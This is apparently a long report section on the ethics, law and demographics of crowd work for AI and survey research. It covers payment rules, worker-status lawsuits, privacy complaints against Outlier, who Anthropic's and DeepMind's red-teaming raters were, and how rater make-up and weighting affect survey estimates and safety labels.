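The Government of Canada's *Use of Crowdsourcing Platforms for Recruitment in Research* directly addresses unpaid work. It applies to researchers at institutions bound by Canada's research-ethics policy, wherever the platform is based, but not to commercial platforms. It distinguishes research participants from other contributors much as Kaushik and colleagues do. People who contribute ideas to an open-source program are not research participants if the study concerns the software and collects no personal data.

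Canadian guidance is stricter about withdrawal than Benbunan-Fich, who saw an all-or-nothing fee as an offer and not a threat. It treats refusing to pay a promised incentive, for instance because someone didn't finish, as undue influence that makes that person's consent involuntary. People who leave keep whatever was due to them at that point, which depends on what the consent form promised. Someone who leaves a $2.50 survey 40% of the way through should get the full $2.50 if the form promised everyone a lump sum, or $1.00 if it promised payment in proportion to progress.

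The guidance is less clear about whether researchers may promise a lump sum only to those who finish. It tells researchers to state which completed tasks earn which payment, which seems to allow such a condition, but it also advises against withholding money for incomplete participation. It suggests dividing a long task into shorter sessions and paying for each one, which avoids the problem.

In one of the five scenarios in the Canadian guidance, researchers denied payment to participants who had finished too quickly, taken the survey more than once or given inconsistent answers, without having told them that payment depended on any of this. Under the guidance, the researchers should pay what they promised. They may exclude the unreliable data, and the consent form should explain when they might do so, separately from the promise of payment. They may also announce in advance that they will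 pay each person for only one response. A Canadian researcher who rejected an exceptionally fast submission on Prolific without having warned participants that payment depended on speed could therefore comply with the platform's rules and still go against the national guidance.

US researchers get more of their instructions from their own universities. BYU's IRB, for example, requires researchers to describe their grounds for rejecting work, whether they will tell participants, and how they will handle disputes. It urges caution about rejecting anyone's work and says the consent form should state whether incomplete responses will go unpaid.

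Ethics boards may not side with workers. Most of the ethics-board staff Xia interviewed supported using failed attention checks as grounds for rejecting work. One director reported feeling threatened while helping researchers deal with workers who had complained.

### Employee or contractor?

US minimum wage law protects crowd workers if they are employees, but not if they are independent contractors. A contract that calls a worker a contractor doesn't settle the question. Courts look at the actual working relationship, especially whether the worker depends economically on the company or is in business for themselves. The Labor Department has changed its guidance on this test several times since 2021.

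California's test favours workers more. For most purposes, it presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things: that the worker is free from its control, that the work falls outside its usual business, and that the worker has an independent trade of the same kind. The second condition looks difficult to meet for a company whose business is selling labelled data. Taking a short university survey is much less like employment, since the researcher has no continuing relationship with the worker.

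Workers have begun to sue data firms under these rules. Dzieza reported in *Another ai data annotation company gets sued* on a class action in California against Surge AI. The plaintiffs allege that the company tightly controlled how and when contractors worked and didn't pay for the extensive training and tests they had to complete before joining a project. The plaintiffs' law firm had earlier brought a similar case against Scale AI. The allegation about unpaid training matches what US data workers told TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union.

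Government enforcement has been weaker. The local news site Gazetteer SF reported that the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation of Scale AI. Scale AI said that its teams work hard to ensure contributors are paid fairly and that it would defend itself against inaccurate claims. Dropping the investigation does not establish that the workers were contractors, so courts can still decide that question.

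The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides, and applies to platforms that organise work performed in the EU even if they are based elsewhere. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls a worker, the law presumes an employment relationship unless the platform proves otherwise.

Several of the directive's rules that affect rejected work also protect self-employed people. If an automated system makes or supports a decision to refuse payment, the platform must give written reasons, and the worker can ask for a review. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account. A platform covered by the directive could not stay out of a dispute over an automated refusal the way Amazon did.

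Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Workers generally can't rely on a directive in a case against a private company, so their protection depends on whether their own country has passed the necessary legislation. It also depends on how that country defines direction and control, which the directive leaves to each state.

International rules are further off. The International Labour Organization (ILO) is a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions all vote. In June 2025, its annual conference decided that the ILO's new standards on platform work should include a binding convention, and planned to settle the final text in June 2026. An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it and normally takes effect a year after the second ratification, so even one adopted that June could not have been in force by December 2026.

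### The complaints against Outlier

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects freelancers as well as employees. According to *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), by the privacy group noyb, the group filed five GDPR complaints against Scale AI's platform Outlier on 27 October 2026, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. It estimates that Outlier has more than 900,000 freelance workers.

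The complaints concern tracking, identity checks and unanswered requests for personal data. *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that one Dutch worker's network traffic, recorded in May, showed connections to trackers linked to LinkedIn, Google and several analytics companies. In the French complaint, noyb alleges that one of these trackers logged cursor movements and keyboard input and sent data every few seconds. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) also lists advertising trackers from TikTok and Facebook.

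According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, researchers at DiPLab, a Paris-based collective, could turn the recorded data into a video replay of a whole work session. Workers also had to send identity documents and videos of their faces to an outside company, Persona. The complaints describe these checks as invasive and repeated without explanation.

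Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It said that it discloses its data practices and requires contributors' consent, and that it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. It also said that a separate tool, which records time and screen activity, runs only on some projects and that contributors choose to switch it on. The regulators had made no findings when noyb filed.

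The company has a legitimate concern about fraud, because worker accounts are traded and clients paying for human judgement want to know that a human supplied it. But fraud prevention doesn't obviously explain a connection to an advertising network. The consent defence also has a weakness, because the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and a worker who has to accept tracking to earn anything has little freedom to refuse. However, a company can sometimes justify collecting data on other grounds, such as a legitimate interest in security.

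Close monitoring could also affect the dispute over employment status, because the more closely a platform watches and directs its workers, the harder it is to argue that they run their own businesses.

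## Who are the crowd workers in US-based samples?

Hawkins and Mittelstadt found that few AI papers describe the people who produced their data. A label such as "US-based" gives the workers' country but not their age, schooling, religion or politics, and workers on Mechanical Turk differed from the US public in all four.

### Mechanical Turk and the US public

In early 2010, Berinsky, Huber and Lenz paid 551 US workers 50 cents each to take a ten-minute political survey. *Evaluating Online Labor Markets for Experimental Research* (2012) compares the workers' answers with two high-quality national surveys, the government's Current Population Survey and the American National Election Studies, which covers voters' views. A later sample of 446 US workers, published in 2019, allows a similar comparison. Both samples of workers included only those with an approval rate of at least 95%.

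| Trait | Mechanical Turk, 2010 | US public, 2008 | Mechanical Turk, published 2019 | US public, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 32.3 | 46.0 | 36.5 | 49.6 |
| White | 83.5% | 81.2% | 75.3% | 76.9% |
| Black | 4.4% | 11.8% | 9.4% | 12.7% |
| Hispanic | 6.7% | 13.7% | 7.9% | 17.8% |
| Never married | 50.6% | 25.7% | 50.8% | 34.6% |

Workers differed from the public most obviously in age. In the later sample, about 4% of workers were 60 or older, compared with 33% of the public. Workers were also much better educated, as 65% had a college degree, compared with 27% nationally. Even so, the median worker's household earned $45,000 in 2010, compared with $55,000 for the median US household, probably because the workers were young.

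Workers were also less religious and further to the left than the public. In 2010, 42% of workers had no religion, compared with 27% of the public. In the later sample, 39% were atheist or agnostic, three times the national share. That sample was 44% Democratic and 20% Republican, compared with 33% and 29% of the public.

Berinsky and colleagues still thought Mechanical Turk was a good pool for experiments compared with the samples political scientists normally used. More than half of the US experiments they found in three leading journals relied on convenience samples, such as students or passers-by. A commercial internet panel was also unrepresentative. Its members had more schooling than the Mechanical Turk workers, and 90% said they had voted in 2008, compared with 71% on Mechanical Turk and 70% in the national election survey. But they warned against generalising from Mechanical Turk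 when older or more conservative people might respond differently, since it had few of either.

Market-research panels can be more representative of the public, but their data can be of lower quality. Researchers also gave the later survey to 782 members of such panels. It began with four vocabulary questions, such as which word is closest in meaning to "moody". About 32% of the panel members missed at least one, compared with 6% of the Mechanical Turk workers. Among the panel members who passed, 26% were 60 or over and 17% were atheist or agnostic, which is much closer to the national figures.

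However, removing the people who failed made the panel sample less diverse. Black people made up 13.5% of those who failed and 7.3% of those who passed, Hispanic people 11.8% and 7.1%, and people without a degree 57% and 48%. Some careless people may have misreported their race or schooling, which would explain part of the gap. But a vocabulary test also removes attentive people with less education or weaker English, so a researcher who adds one should compare the sample's demographics before and after.

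These percentages aren't reliable estimates for Prolific's US pool in 2025 or 2026. Before launching a study on Prolific, a researcher can see how many active participants match each filter, which is a better guide than a profile of a closed marketplace. Prolific also offers samples matched to the US population on traits such as age, sex and ethnicity. Matching on those traits removes the age gap but doesn't guarantee a representative mix of education or religion, where Mechanical Turk workers also differed greatly from the public.

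### Anthropic's workers

Ganguli and colleagues asked their red teamers to fill in a demographic survey, and 115 of the 324 did. Sixty were women, 54 were men and one was non-binary. None was aged 18 to 24 and two were 65 or over. Ninety-four were white, ten were Black, three were Asian and one was Hispanic. Seventy-four had at least a college degree, and 106 reported no disability.

The paper's text says that 79% of the workers were white and 66% were college graduates, while its table works out to 82% and 64%. By either figure, the workers held college degrees at about twice the national rate, which the paper gives as 32.9%.

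The comparison on race is more misleading. The paper describes white workers as "slightly over-represented" relative to the census figure of 75.8%, but that figure includes people who are both white and Hispanic. The survey listed "Hispanic" as an alternative to "White", and its table places each respondent in a single category. The closer match is the share of Americans who are white and not Hispanic, about 59%, which means white workers were over-represented by more than 20 percentage points.

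About 19% of Americans are Hispanic, so a representative group of 115 would have had about 22 Hispanic members instead of one. A few Hispanic workers may have chosen "White", and the 209 who didn't answer may have been more diverse. But even if 19% of those 209 were Hispanic, the share among all 324 workers would have been only about 13%.

That year, Anthropic also published a demographic table for its project to train its assistant, with one column for 115 "general" workers. The counts for gender, age, ethnicity and education are identical to those in the red-teaming table, so both tables almost certainly come from the same survey and can't be treated as independent evidence about Anthropic's crowd workers.

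The second column covers 28 of the roughly 30 select workers. Nobody was 55 or older, and 23 were between 25 and 44. Nineteen were white, three Asian, one Black and one Hispanic. Because the select workers have their own column, the red-teaming table may leave out some of the people who worked most closely with Anthropic.

### A deliberately mixed group

Google DeepMind tried to avoid this kind of imbalance in *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), which recruited 313 US residents to attack a chatbot and judge the results. The researchers sought an even spread across gender and ethnicity so that people from a given group could judge attacks aimed at that group. The last column of the table gives approximate census figures, which for the two age rows are shares of the adult population.

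| Trait | Anthropic general workers (115) | Anthropic select workers (28) | STAR (313) | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 52% | 46% | 56% | 51% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 0% | 7% | 14% | 12% |
| Aged 55 or over | 16% | 0% | 4% | 38% |
| White | 82% | 68% | 55% | 59% (not Hispanic) |
| Black | 9% | 4% | 24% | 14% |
| Hispanic | 1% | 4% | 13% | 19% |
| Asian | 3% | 11% | 7% | 6% |
| College degree | 64% | 71% | not given | 33% |

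STAR participants could choose more than one ethnicity, and the information is missing for 10.5% of them.

The STAR group was more ethnically mixed, but it didn't match the US population. The proportion of Black participants was nearly twice the national figure, which makes sense for a project that needed enough Black judges. There were almost two women for every man. Only about three of the 313 people were 65 or over, so older Americans were as scarce as in Anthropic's survey. Weidinger and colleagues set out to balance gender and ethnicity, but not age, and their efforts did little to make the group representative by age.

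How a survey asks about a trait also affects the result. In STAR, 33% of participants reported anxiety, 16% reported depression, and 46% reported no disability. In Anthropic's survey, 92% reported no disability, but the options were difficulties with hearing, vision, thinking, walking and self-care, plus "Other". The gap between 46% and 92% therefore doesn't measure how much the two groups differed in health.

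### Fifty people and 80% of the attacks

A headcount also doesn't show how much each person contributed. In Anthropic's red-teaming project, about 50 workers produced 80% of the attacks, an average of 1.6% of the dataset each. The other 274 workers averaged about 0.07% each.

An effective number of workers puts this on one scale. Square each worker's share of the attacks, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total:

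50 × 0.016² + 274 × 0.00073² ≈ 0.0129, and 1 / 0.0129 ≈ 77

The sum, 1.3%, is the chance that two attacks picked at random came from the same person. It would be the same if 77 people had each made an equal number of attacks. The effective number of people is actually lower than 77, because this calculation treats the 50 people as equally active and they weren't. In the assistant project, where about 20 people produced 80% of the data, the same method gives an effective number of at most 31.

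Such a small group can easily miss whole parts of the population. Of the 115 survey respondents, one was Hispanic and two were 65 or over. If the 50 were drawn at random from people like these respondents, there would be about a 65% chance that none was Hispanic and about a 42% chance that none was 65 or over.

They probably weren't a random sample of people of their age and ethnicity, either. A worker who made 620 attacks completed 124 sets of five. At half an hour per set, that is 62 hours of trying to provoke a chatbot, for roughly $930 to $1,180. Someone who does this has time to spare, finds the rate acceptable and can tolerate the material. Many others would have stopped after one set.

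Nobody outside the project can tell whether the 50 resembled the rest. The demographic survey was anonymous, so Ganguli and colleagues couldn't link its answers to the attacks or study whether workers' backgrounds affected what they tried. In the public dataset, each worker has an arbitrary number and a label showing whether they came from Upwork. Other researchers can measure how unevenly the work was divided, or limit how many attacks they use from each person, but they can't identify the most active workers.

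### Can the answers be trusted?

All these figures depend on workers describing themselves truthfully. In the survey of Mechanical Turk workers by Huang and colleagues, 52.0% said that questions about age would make them answer untruthfully, compared with 41.5% for gender and 32.2% for education. The main reason was privacy, since 79.6% said they would give a false answer to a question they considered an intrusion. Others worried that the requester would hold the answer against them. Some also found that the options didn't fit, which 38.2% said had happened with questions about gender.

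These percentages measure how many workers would sometimes lie, not how many of their answers are false. A worker who would give a suspicious stranger a false date of birth may still tell a university their true age group. The survey also relied on workers' own reports of lying. Its results are good reason to doubt a demographic table, but they can't be used to correct one.

Money is another motive, and researchers have measured its effect directly. An early sign was that 17% of the people in a study for smokers over 50 had also taken part in a study for athletes under 35.

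Sharpe Wessling, Huber and Netzer (2017), in *MTurk Character Misrepresentation*, then tested this with a panel of 1,108 US workers. They first asked the workers about their traits and possessions in a series of surveys where no answer earned anything extra. Later they offered the same workers studies open only to people with a certain trait, and counted how many changed their earlier answer to get in. In four of the studies, a control group answered the same question when nothing depended on their answer.

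| Requirement | Panel members who met it | Paid respondents who had changed their answer to qualify | Changed their answer in the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a dog or a cat | 70% | 24% | not tested |
| Owns a dog and a cat | 19% | 71% | not tested |
| Owns a kayak | 7% | 83% | 4% |
| Aged 50 or over | 13% | 43% | 0% |
| Raised Catholic | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| Female | 49% | 25% | 0% |

The rarer a trait is, the larger the share of a sample made up of people who falsely claim it, even if the rate of lying stays the same. Suppose 10% of people who lack a trait claim to have it. In a panel of 1,000 with 500 women, 50 men get into a study for women and make up 9% of it. If 70 people in the panel own a kayak, 93 others get into a study for kayak owners and make up 57% of it. A safety team that recruits from a small group, such as Hispanic women over 60, has the same problem.

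The control groups offer some reassurance about ordinary surveys. Nobody in them changed their reported age or sex when there was nothing to gain, so workers weren't clicking at random. But this check would miss a worker who always claims to be ten years younger.

Anthropic's survey was probably more reliable than a screening question, because it was anonymous, people could decline any question and they had no obvious reason to lie. Its counts for the smallest groups are still sensitive to small errors, since a single mistaken click could have doubled the number of Hispanic respondents or reduced it to zero.

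### Better answers and what they cost in privacy

To separate the question from the reward, Sharpe Wessling and colleagues recommend asking about many traits in one short survey, paying everyone who completes it, and later inviting only the people who qualify to a second study that no one else can see. Hiding the key question among others isn't enough if the listing reveals the answer. The kayak question was part of a list of sports equipment, but workers already knew the study was for kayak owners. For the longer term, Sharpe Wessling and colleagues suggest keeping a standing panel and removing people whose answers keep changing.

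Both methods require the researcher to link one person's answers over time, which on Mechanical Turk meant storing the worker ID. Because that ID could expose a worker's identity, storing it to address false answers could increase the fear that leads workers to give them. Telling workers about the link seems to deter few of them. The consent forms in the panel surveys explained it, and only 16 of the 96 people who abandoned a survey did so on the consent page. Those 16 may have included people who expected to lie, which would have made the panel look more honest than the wider pool.

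Prolific builds a similar separation into its platform. Participants fill in a profile, and researchers filter on the stored answers without asking again. Researchers learn less about each participant this way, but Prolific holds the full profile, and participants have to trust the company with it.

Asking for proof is stricter. When one of the researchers behind the kayak study wanted people who had written more than ten reviews on Yelp, almost 900 workers started the study, and all but 33 left when asked for a screenshot. Many of those who left had presumably never written the reviews, but others may have been honest and unwilling to show a stranger their account. The drop-out figure doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

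Linking demographics to red-teaming transcripts would answer the question that Anthropic's anonymous survey couldn't, but it would expose some people more than others. A label such as "white, 35 to 44" could fit dozens of the workers who answered, but only one was Hispanic, and anyone who knew that person had done the work could have used the label to find every offensive message they wrote. Researchers can reduce the risk by using broad categories, withholding labels that fit only a few people, and keeping the linked file private while publishing group totals. These steps protect the smallest groups by hiding them, so they work best alongside recruiting more people from those groups.

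Some simpler steps take almost no effort. Huang and colleagues found that a requester's good reputation and a clear explanation of why the information is needed can partly reduce the problem. A survey can also offer age bands instead of asking for a birth date, let people describe their gender in their own words, allow several ethnicities and include "prefer not to say". Teams should ask only for information they plan to use.

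### "US-based" is one choice among several

Researchers who recruit only in the United States are choosing whose judgement counts. Anthropic did this for data quality. The restriction is also hard to enforce. In the 2010 survey, 32 people whom Mechanical Turk listed as living in the United States, or 5.8%, answered from an internet address abroad. Some may have been travelling, but other workers have since traded accounts and lied about where they live.

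OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and compare answers for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT. Many of them were in South-East and South Asia. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and Filipinos and Bangladeshis each outnumbered Americans.

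## How much do workers' demographics change datasets and survey findings?

A pool of workers can differ a great deal from the public and still give the answer the public would give. The skew does damage only when the over-represented people think differently about the question. For a trait that divides people into two groups, such as having a degree, the error in a simple percentage is

error = (group's share of the sample − its share of the population) × (group's answer − everyone else's answer)

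In the Mechanical Turk sample published in 2019, 65% of workers had a degree, compared with 27% of the public. That imbalance shifts a survey result by less than 1 percentage point if graduates and non-graduates differ by 2 points on the question, and by 7.6 points if they differ by 20.

The effect of a demographically skewed worker pool depends on how researchers use the data. The skew directly biases survey estimates of how common an opinion is. It usually biases an experiment much less if the experiment compares two randomly chosen halves of the same pool, because both halves share the skew. It can also bias labels for contested material, such as whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, wherever demographic groups disagree, and software trained on those labels can inherit the bias.

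### Estimating how common an opinion is

Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, compared two samples that answered the same questions about AI in late 2024. They recruited 1,510 US adults through Prolific's "Representative Sample" option and another 1,099 through Ipsos and other market-research panels, matching the second group on region, education and income as well as age, sex and ethnicity.

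| | Prolific | Ipsos and other panels |
|---|---|---|
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 57% | 66% |
| Believe sentient AI already exists | 11% | 17% |
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 64% | 29% |
| Have none of the listed experiences of AI | 16% | 48% |
| Average politics (1 = very liberal, 5 = very conservative) | 2.83 | 3.14 |

The samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions, although even small gaps are statistically significant in samples this large. People on Prolific saw less risk from AI and had less moral concern for it. Pauketat and colleagues then tested whether traits such as age, income, politics and exposure to AI could explain the differences. These traits accounted for only 4% of the gap in moral concern, and for perceived threat they predicted a gap in the opposite direction. Correcting the Prolific sample for these traits would therefore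 not have reproduced the other sample's results.

The comparison can't show which sample was closer to the truth, because both consisted of people who had signed up to take surveys. Market-research panels can also contain more careless respondents, as the vocabulary test in the 2019 comparison suggested. If careless respondents tend to agree with any statement in a survey, they would inflate support for a ban.

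A better benchmark is a probability sample, in which researchers draw people at random from a list covering nearly the whole population. *Digital Technologies and Sampling* (2025), from the German social science institute GESIS, compares 800 people recruited this way with 1,768 who had clicked on adverts on Facebook or Instagram. In 2023, the advert group was twice as likely to use ChatGPT regularly. Across all the answers about ChatGPT use, the two groups' percentages differed by a relative average of 37%, which would turn 10% in one group into 13.7% in the other. The average difference was smaller, at 15%, for opinions on four statements about AI, such as whether companies could easily misuse it.

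A much larger gap appeared in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023), which describes a US project on public input into AI policy. In the project's sample, 31% were more excited than concerned about AI and 26% were more concerned than excited. Pew, which uses probability sampling, found 10% and 52%. The project educated its participants about the issue they were discussing, so some of the difference could be due to what they learned rather than who took part.

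Most people invited to join a probability sample decline, which is a weakness of the method. Pew Research Center recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, but the cumulative response rate for a 2026 survey of 5,119 adults was 3%. Random sampling still has an advantage over crowdsourcing, because nearly everyone can be invited, not only people who have heard of the platform.

### Testing whether something has an effect

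Suppose a researcher shows an essay about AI risk to a random half of a sample and compares the two halves' levels of concern. If the essay raises concern by 10 points among graduates and non-graduates alike, the average effect is 10 points whatever the share of graduates. The share matters if the essay affects the two groups differently. If it raises concern by 4 points among graduates and 16 points among everyone else, the average effect is 8.3 points in a sample with 64% graduates, but 12.0 points in a population with 33% graduates.

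Mullinix, Leeper and colleagues (2015), in *The Generalizability of Survey Experiments*, repeated 20 experiments on Mechanical Turk that other researchers had run on a probability sample of Americans. They used the same wording and similar numbers of people so they could compare the results. The topics included mortgage foreclosures, terrorism suspects, smallpox vaccine and surnames after marriage.

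In 15 of the 20 experiments, both samples led to the same conclusion about whether the main treatment had an effect and in which direction. Sixteen of the experiments had a second treatment, and the samples agreed on 14 of these, making 29 matches out of 36. The two samples never produced significant effects in opposite directions.

In all seven mismatches, one sample showed a significant effect and the other did not. That can happen when two nearly equal estimates fall on either side of the threshold for significance. The effect sizes differed significantly in only one of the seven, an experiment on political party labels. The other mismatches included experiments on environmental values, fatherhood and race, and one called "With God on Our Side". Mullinix and colleagues warn against using Mechanical Turk to study effects that depend on religion, because its workers were much less religious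 than the public, but they don't say that this caused the mismatch.

Much of Mechanical Turk's appeal for experiments is its low cost. Each experiment cost about $15,000 on the probability sample and about $500 on Mechanical Turk, partly because participants received only about 40 cents. The researchers left out experiments aimed at particular groups, such as parents or Democrats, so the 81% match rate applies only to questions meant for everyone. It doesn't show that a young pool would work for a study of, say, how older Americans respond to AI-written propaganda.

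### Weighting a skewed sample

*Weighting* means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on chosen traits. Suppose 1,000 people judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful (their opinions are invented for this example).

| | Share of sample | Share of population | Weight | Call the reply harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 64% | 33% | 0.52 | 40% |
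| Everyone else | 36% | 67% | 1.86 | 60% |

Each weight is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Weighting raises the result from 47.2% (0.64 × 40 + 0.36 × 60) to 53.4% (0.33 × 40 + 0.67 × 60), which changes a minority into a majority.

It also makes the result less precise, because the estimate now depends heavily on the 360 people without degrees. The usual formula for the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares:

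1,000² / (640 × 0.516² + 360 × 1.861²) ≈ 706

The 1,000 respondents therefore give about as precise an estimate as 706 people from a sample that needed no weighting. Weighting widens the margin of error from 3.1 points to 3.7, a small increase compared with the 6.2-point error it removes. If the two groups had differed by only 2 points, weighting would have removed an error of 0.6 points and widened the margin by about as much.

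Weighting reduced the effective size of Pauketat and colleagues' Prolific sample from 1,510 people to 1,269. Pew's sample of 5,119 people has a margin of error of 1.6 points, which corresponds to an effective sample of roughly 3,750. The Prolific sample lost a smaller share because quotas had already matched it on the traits used for weighting.

Weighting by education assumes that the non-graduates in the sample think like other non-graduates. Suppose 60% of non-graduates who do crowd work call the reply harmful, but 75% of all non-graduates would. The true population figure is then about 63%, but weighting still gives 53.4%. Weighting by education can't close that gap, because the difference is between people with the same education.

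Weighting also works badly when a group is almost absent. Anthropic's red-teaming survey had one Hispanic respondent out of 115. Weighting that person up to 19% of the total would count them about 22 times and reduce the effective sample to about 24 people. A group with no respondents can't be weighted at all. Weighting by age and race separately, rather than in combination, can also produce the right shares of older people and Black people but too few older Black people.

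When Mullinix and colleagues weighted their Mechanical Turk data by sex, age, race, education and region, two of the seven mismatches disappeared, but the gap between the samples widened in two other comparisons. Weighting is still worth trying for estimates of opinion, where the raw figure is often clearly wrong. For experiments, it is better to report both the weighted and unweighted results.

### Do different groups see harm differently?

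Demographics can affect labels only if groups disagree about the material. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested this by asking 641 US workers on Mechanical Turk, chosen for racial and political variety, to rate the same 15 social media posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were anti-Black, five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swearing but no slurs. The workers also answered questions about their beliefs, including a scale measuring denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

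The workers' beliefs mattered more than their race. Those who scored higher on the racist-beliefs scale rated the anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57), and the scale accounted for about a third of the variation in those ratings. More conservative workers also rated the posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.44). Black workers rated the posts' offensiveness at 3.85 out of 5 on average and white workers at 3.59, and the two groups' ratings of racism did not differ significantly.

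Sap and colleagues also asked 173 people to rate 571 posts, six to a post, as in an ordinary labelling project. Conservative raters were more likely to call posts in African American English racist, but the rater's own race again made no clear difference. A team that balanced its raters by race but ignored politics could therefore still get skewed labels.

For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues at Google had 123 US raters all judge the same 350 chatbot conversations. Ordinary projects use three to five raters per conversation, too few to compare groups. In each conversation, a person had tried to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and one "yes" was enough to count a conversation as unsafe. The researchers aimed for equal numbers in each ethnic and age group, but the youngest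 group ended up the largest, with 56 people.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed these ratings together with others from the United States and India. In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Of the 25 white raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. With groups this small, each percentage has a margin of error of about 19 points, but the 34-point gap is still unlikely to be chance. Homan and colleagues chose this example to illustrate disagreement, so it isn't typical.

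Across all 1,340 conversations, neither ethnicity nor gender alone had a clear effect, but some combinations did. East Asian women were about half as likely as white men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to. Age also mattered, but the paper's text and a chart caption contradict each other about whether older raters saw more danger or less. Some ethnic groups were very small, including one of 10 Indigenous raters, so findings about them need repeating.

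Google DeepMind's STAR project tested whether people judge attacks on their own group differently. Weidinger and colleagues normally assigned each conversation to raters from the group it targeted, but they also collected ratings from outsiders for comparison. Raters from the targeted group judged that the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders. For the rule on stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper's text reports a larger overall gap, 45% against 30%, but its table gives 45% against 39%.

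Raters from the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while other raters more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive remark.

### Individuals differ more than groups

Other researchers have found that demographics are little help in predicting how a given person will label a text. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained software on about 22 labels from each of 5,002 US workers to predict whether each worker would call a comment toxic. They then added workers' gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they also assigned workers to groups at random.

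Demographic information did not significantly improve the predictions for any group. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the score for women was 62.2 without gender information, 62.3 with it and 62.4 with the random groups. The paper's title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analysed four datasets of harmful-language ratings, allowing for some people being harsher raters than others. Without this adjustment, one harsh rater who labels 50 posts can look like 50 independent pieces of evidence about women, or about people over 60. After the adjustment, no rater trait had a clear effect by itself in two of the datasets, although an earlier analysis of one of those two had found effects of age and gender.

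Some effects depended on both the rater and the text. In one dataset, hateful words changed older people's ratings more than younger people's. When Maurer and colleagues split the raters of another dataset into two similar halves, only about half of the clear effects appeared in both. In the largest dataset, the most reliable predictors of a toxicity rating were whether the rater was fine with seeing the post and whether they thought it should be removed. Those questions are so close to the toxicity rating that they explain little about why people disagree.

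Demographics can be a poor guide to one person's answer and still change a pool's average, so these studies don't show that the make-up of a pool hardly matters. In the weighting example, 60% of non-graduates called the reply harmful, so guessing "harmful" for every non-graduate would be wrong 40% of the time. The difference between graduates and non-graduates still moved the overall result by 6.2 points.

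The results from Maurer and colleagues bear more directly on averages, but their method deliberately shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero, and one of the two datasets had only 262 raters. The results are good evidence against large, general differences between groups such as men and women, but they don't rule out modest differences, or large ones on particular topics.

### From raters to models

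Software trained on people's ratings can learn their views. Sap and colleagues compared their workers' ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used commercial tool for detecting toxic comments. On anti-Black posts, the tool's scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of workers who were high on the racist-beliefs scale (0.29) than with those of workers who were low on it (0.17). The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and they describe the comparison as a pilot.

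The best-known early measurement for language models is *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues. They compared language models' answers to questions from national US opinion surveys with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The mismatch was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Some models trained on human feedback leaned left, and the models reflected the views of widowed people and people over 65 especially poorly. These models are now several generations old. The study also couldn't isolate the raters' influence, because a model's opinions also come from its training text and its developer's rules.

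Researchers have since tried to gather preferences from more kinds of people. For PRISM, a 2024 dataset, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to hold about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models, and linked each person's ratings to a profile of their background and values. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out rules for its models. It reported that most people agreed with the rules, and it changed some of the rules where people disagreed.

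Meta's Community Alignment dataset, also from 2025, is much larger, with nearly 200,000 comparisons of model answers by about 15,000 people in five countries. Meta's researchers found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of the 21 models they tested. This seriously limits preference data of any kind, because raters can only choose between the answers on the screen. If those answers reflect the same values, even a perfectly representative group of raters can't teach the model any others. The researchers recommended deliberately generating candidate answers that differ.

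Konya and colleagues collected policies instead of preferences between answers. People learned about an issue, such as how a chatbot should handle requests for medical advice, then wrote responses and voted on one another's. The researchers selected the responses with the broadest support across demographic groups, and GPT-4 turned them into draft rules. Experts and a new group of participants revised the draft before a final vote. Each run took two weeks, involved more than 1,500 people and cost about $10,000. The three resulting policies won 75 to 81% support overall, and at least 70% in every demographic group. Participants voted on a policy designed to be acceptable to most of them, so the votes don't show that they would have preferred it to a rival policy.

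### How quality control changes the sample

Discarding people who fail quality checks can skew a carefully recruited sample. In *Separating the Shirkers from the Workers?* (2014), Berinsky, Margolis and Sances found that people who fail attention checks differ from those who pass in traits such as age, race and education.

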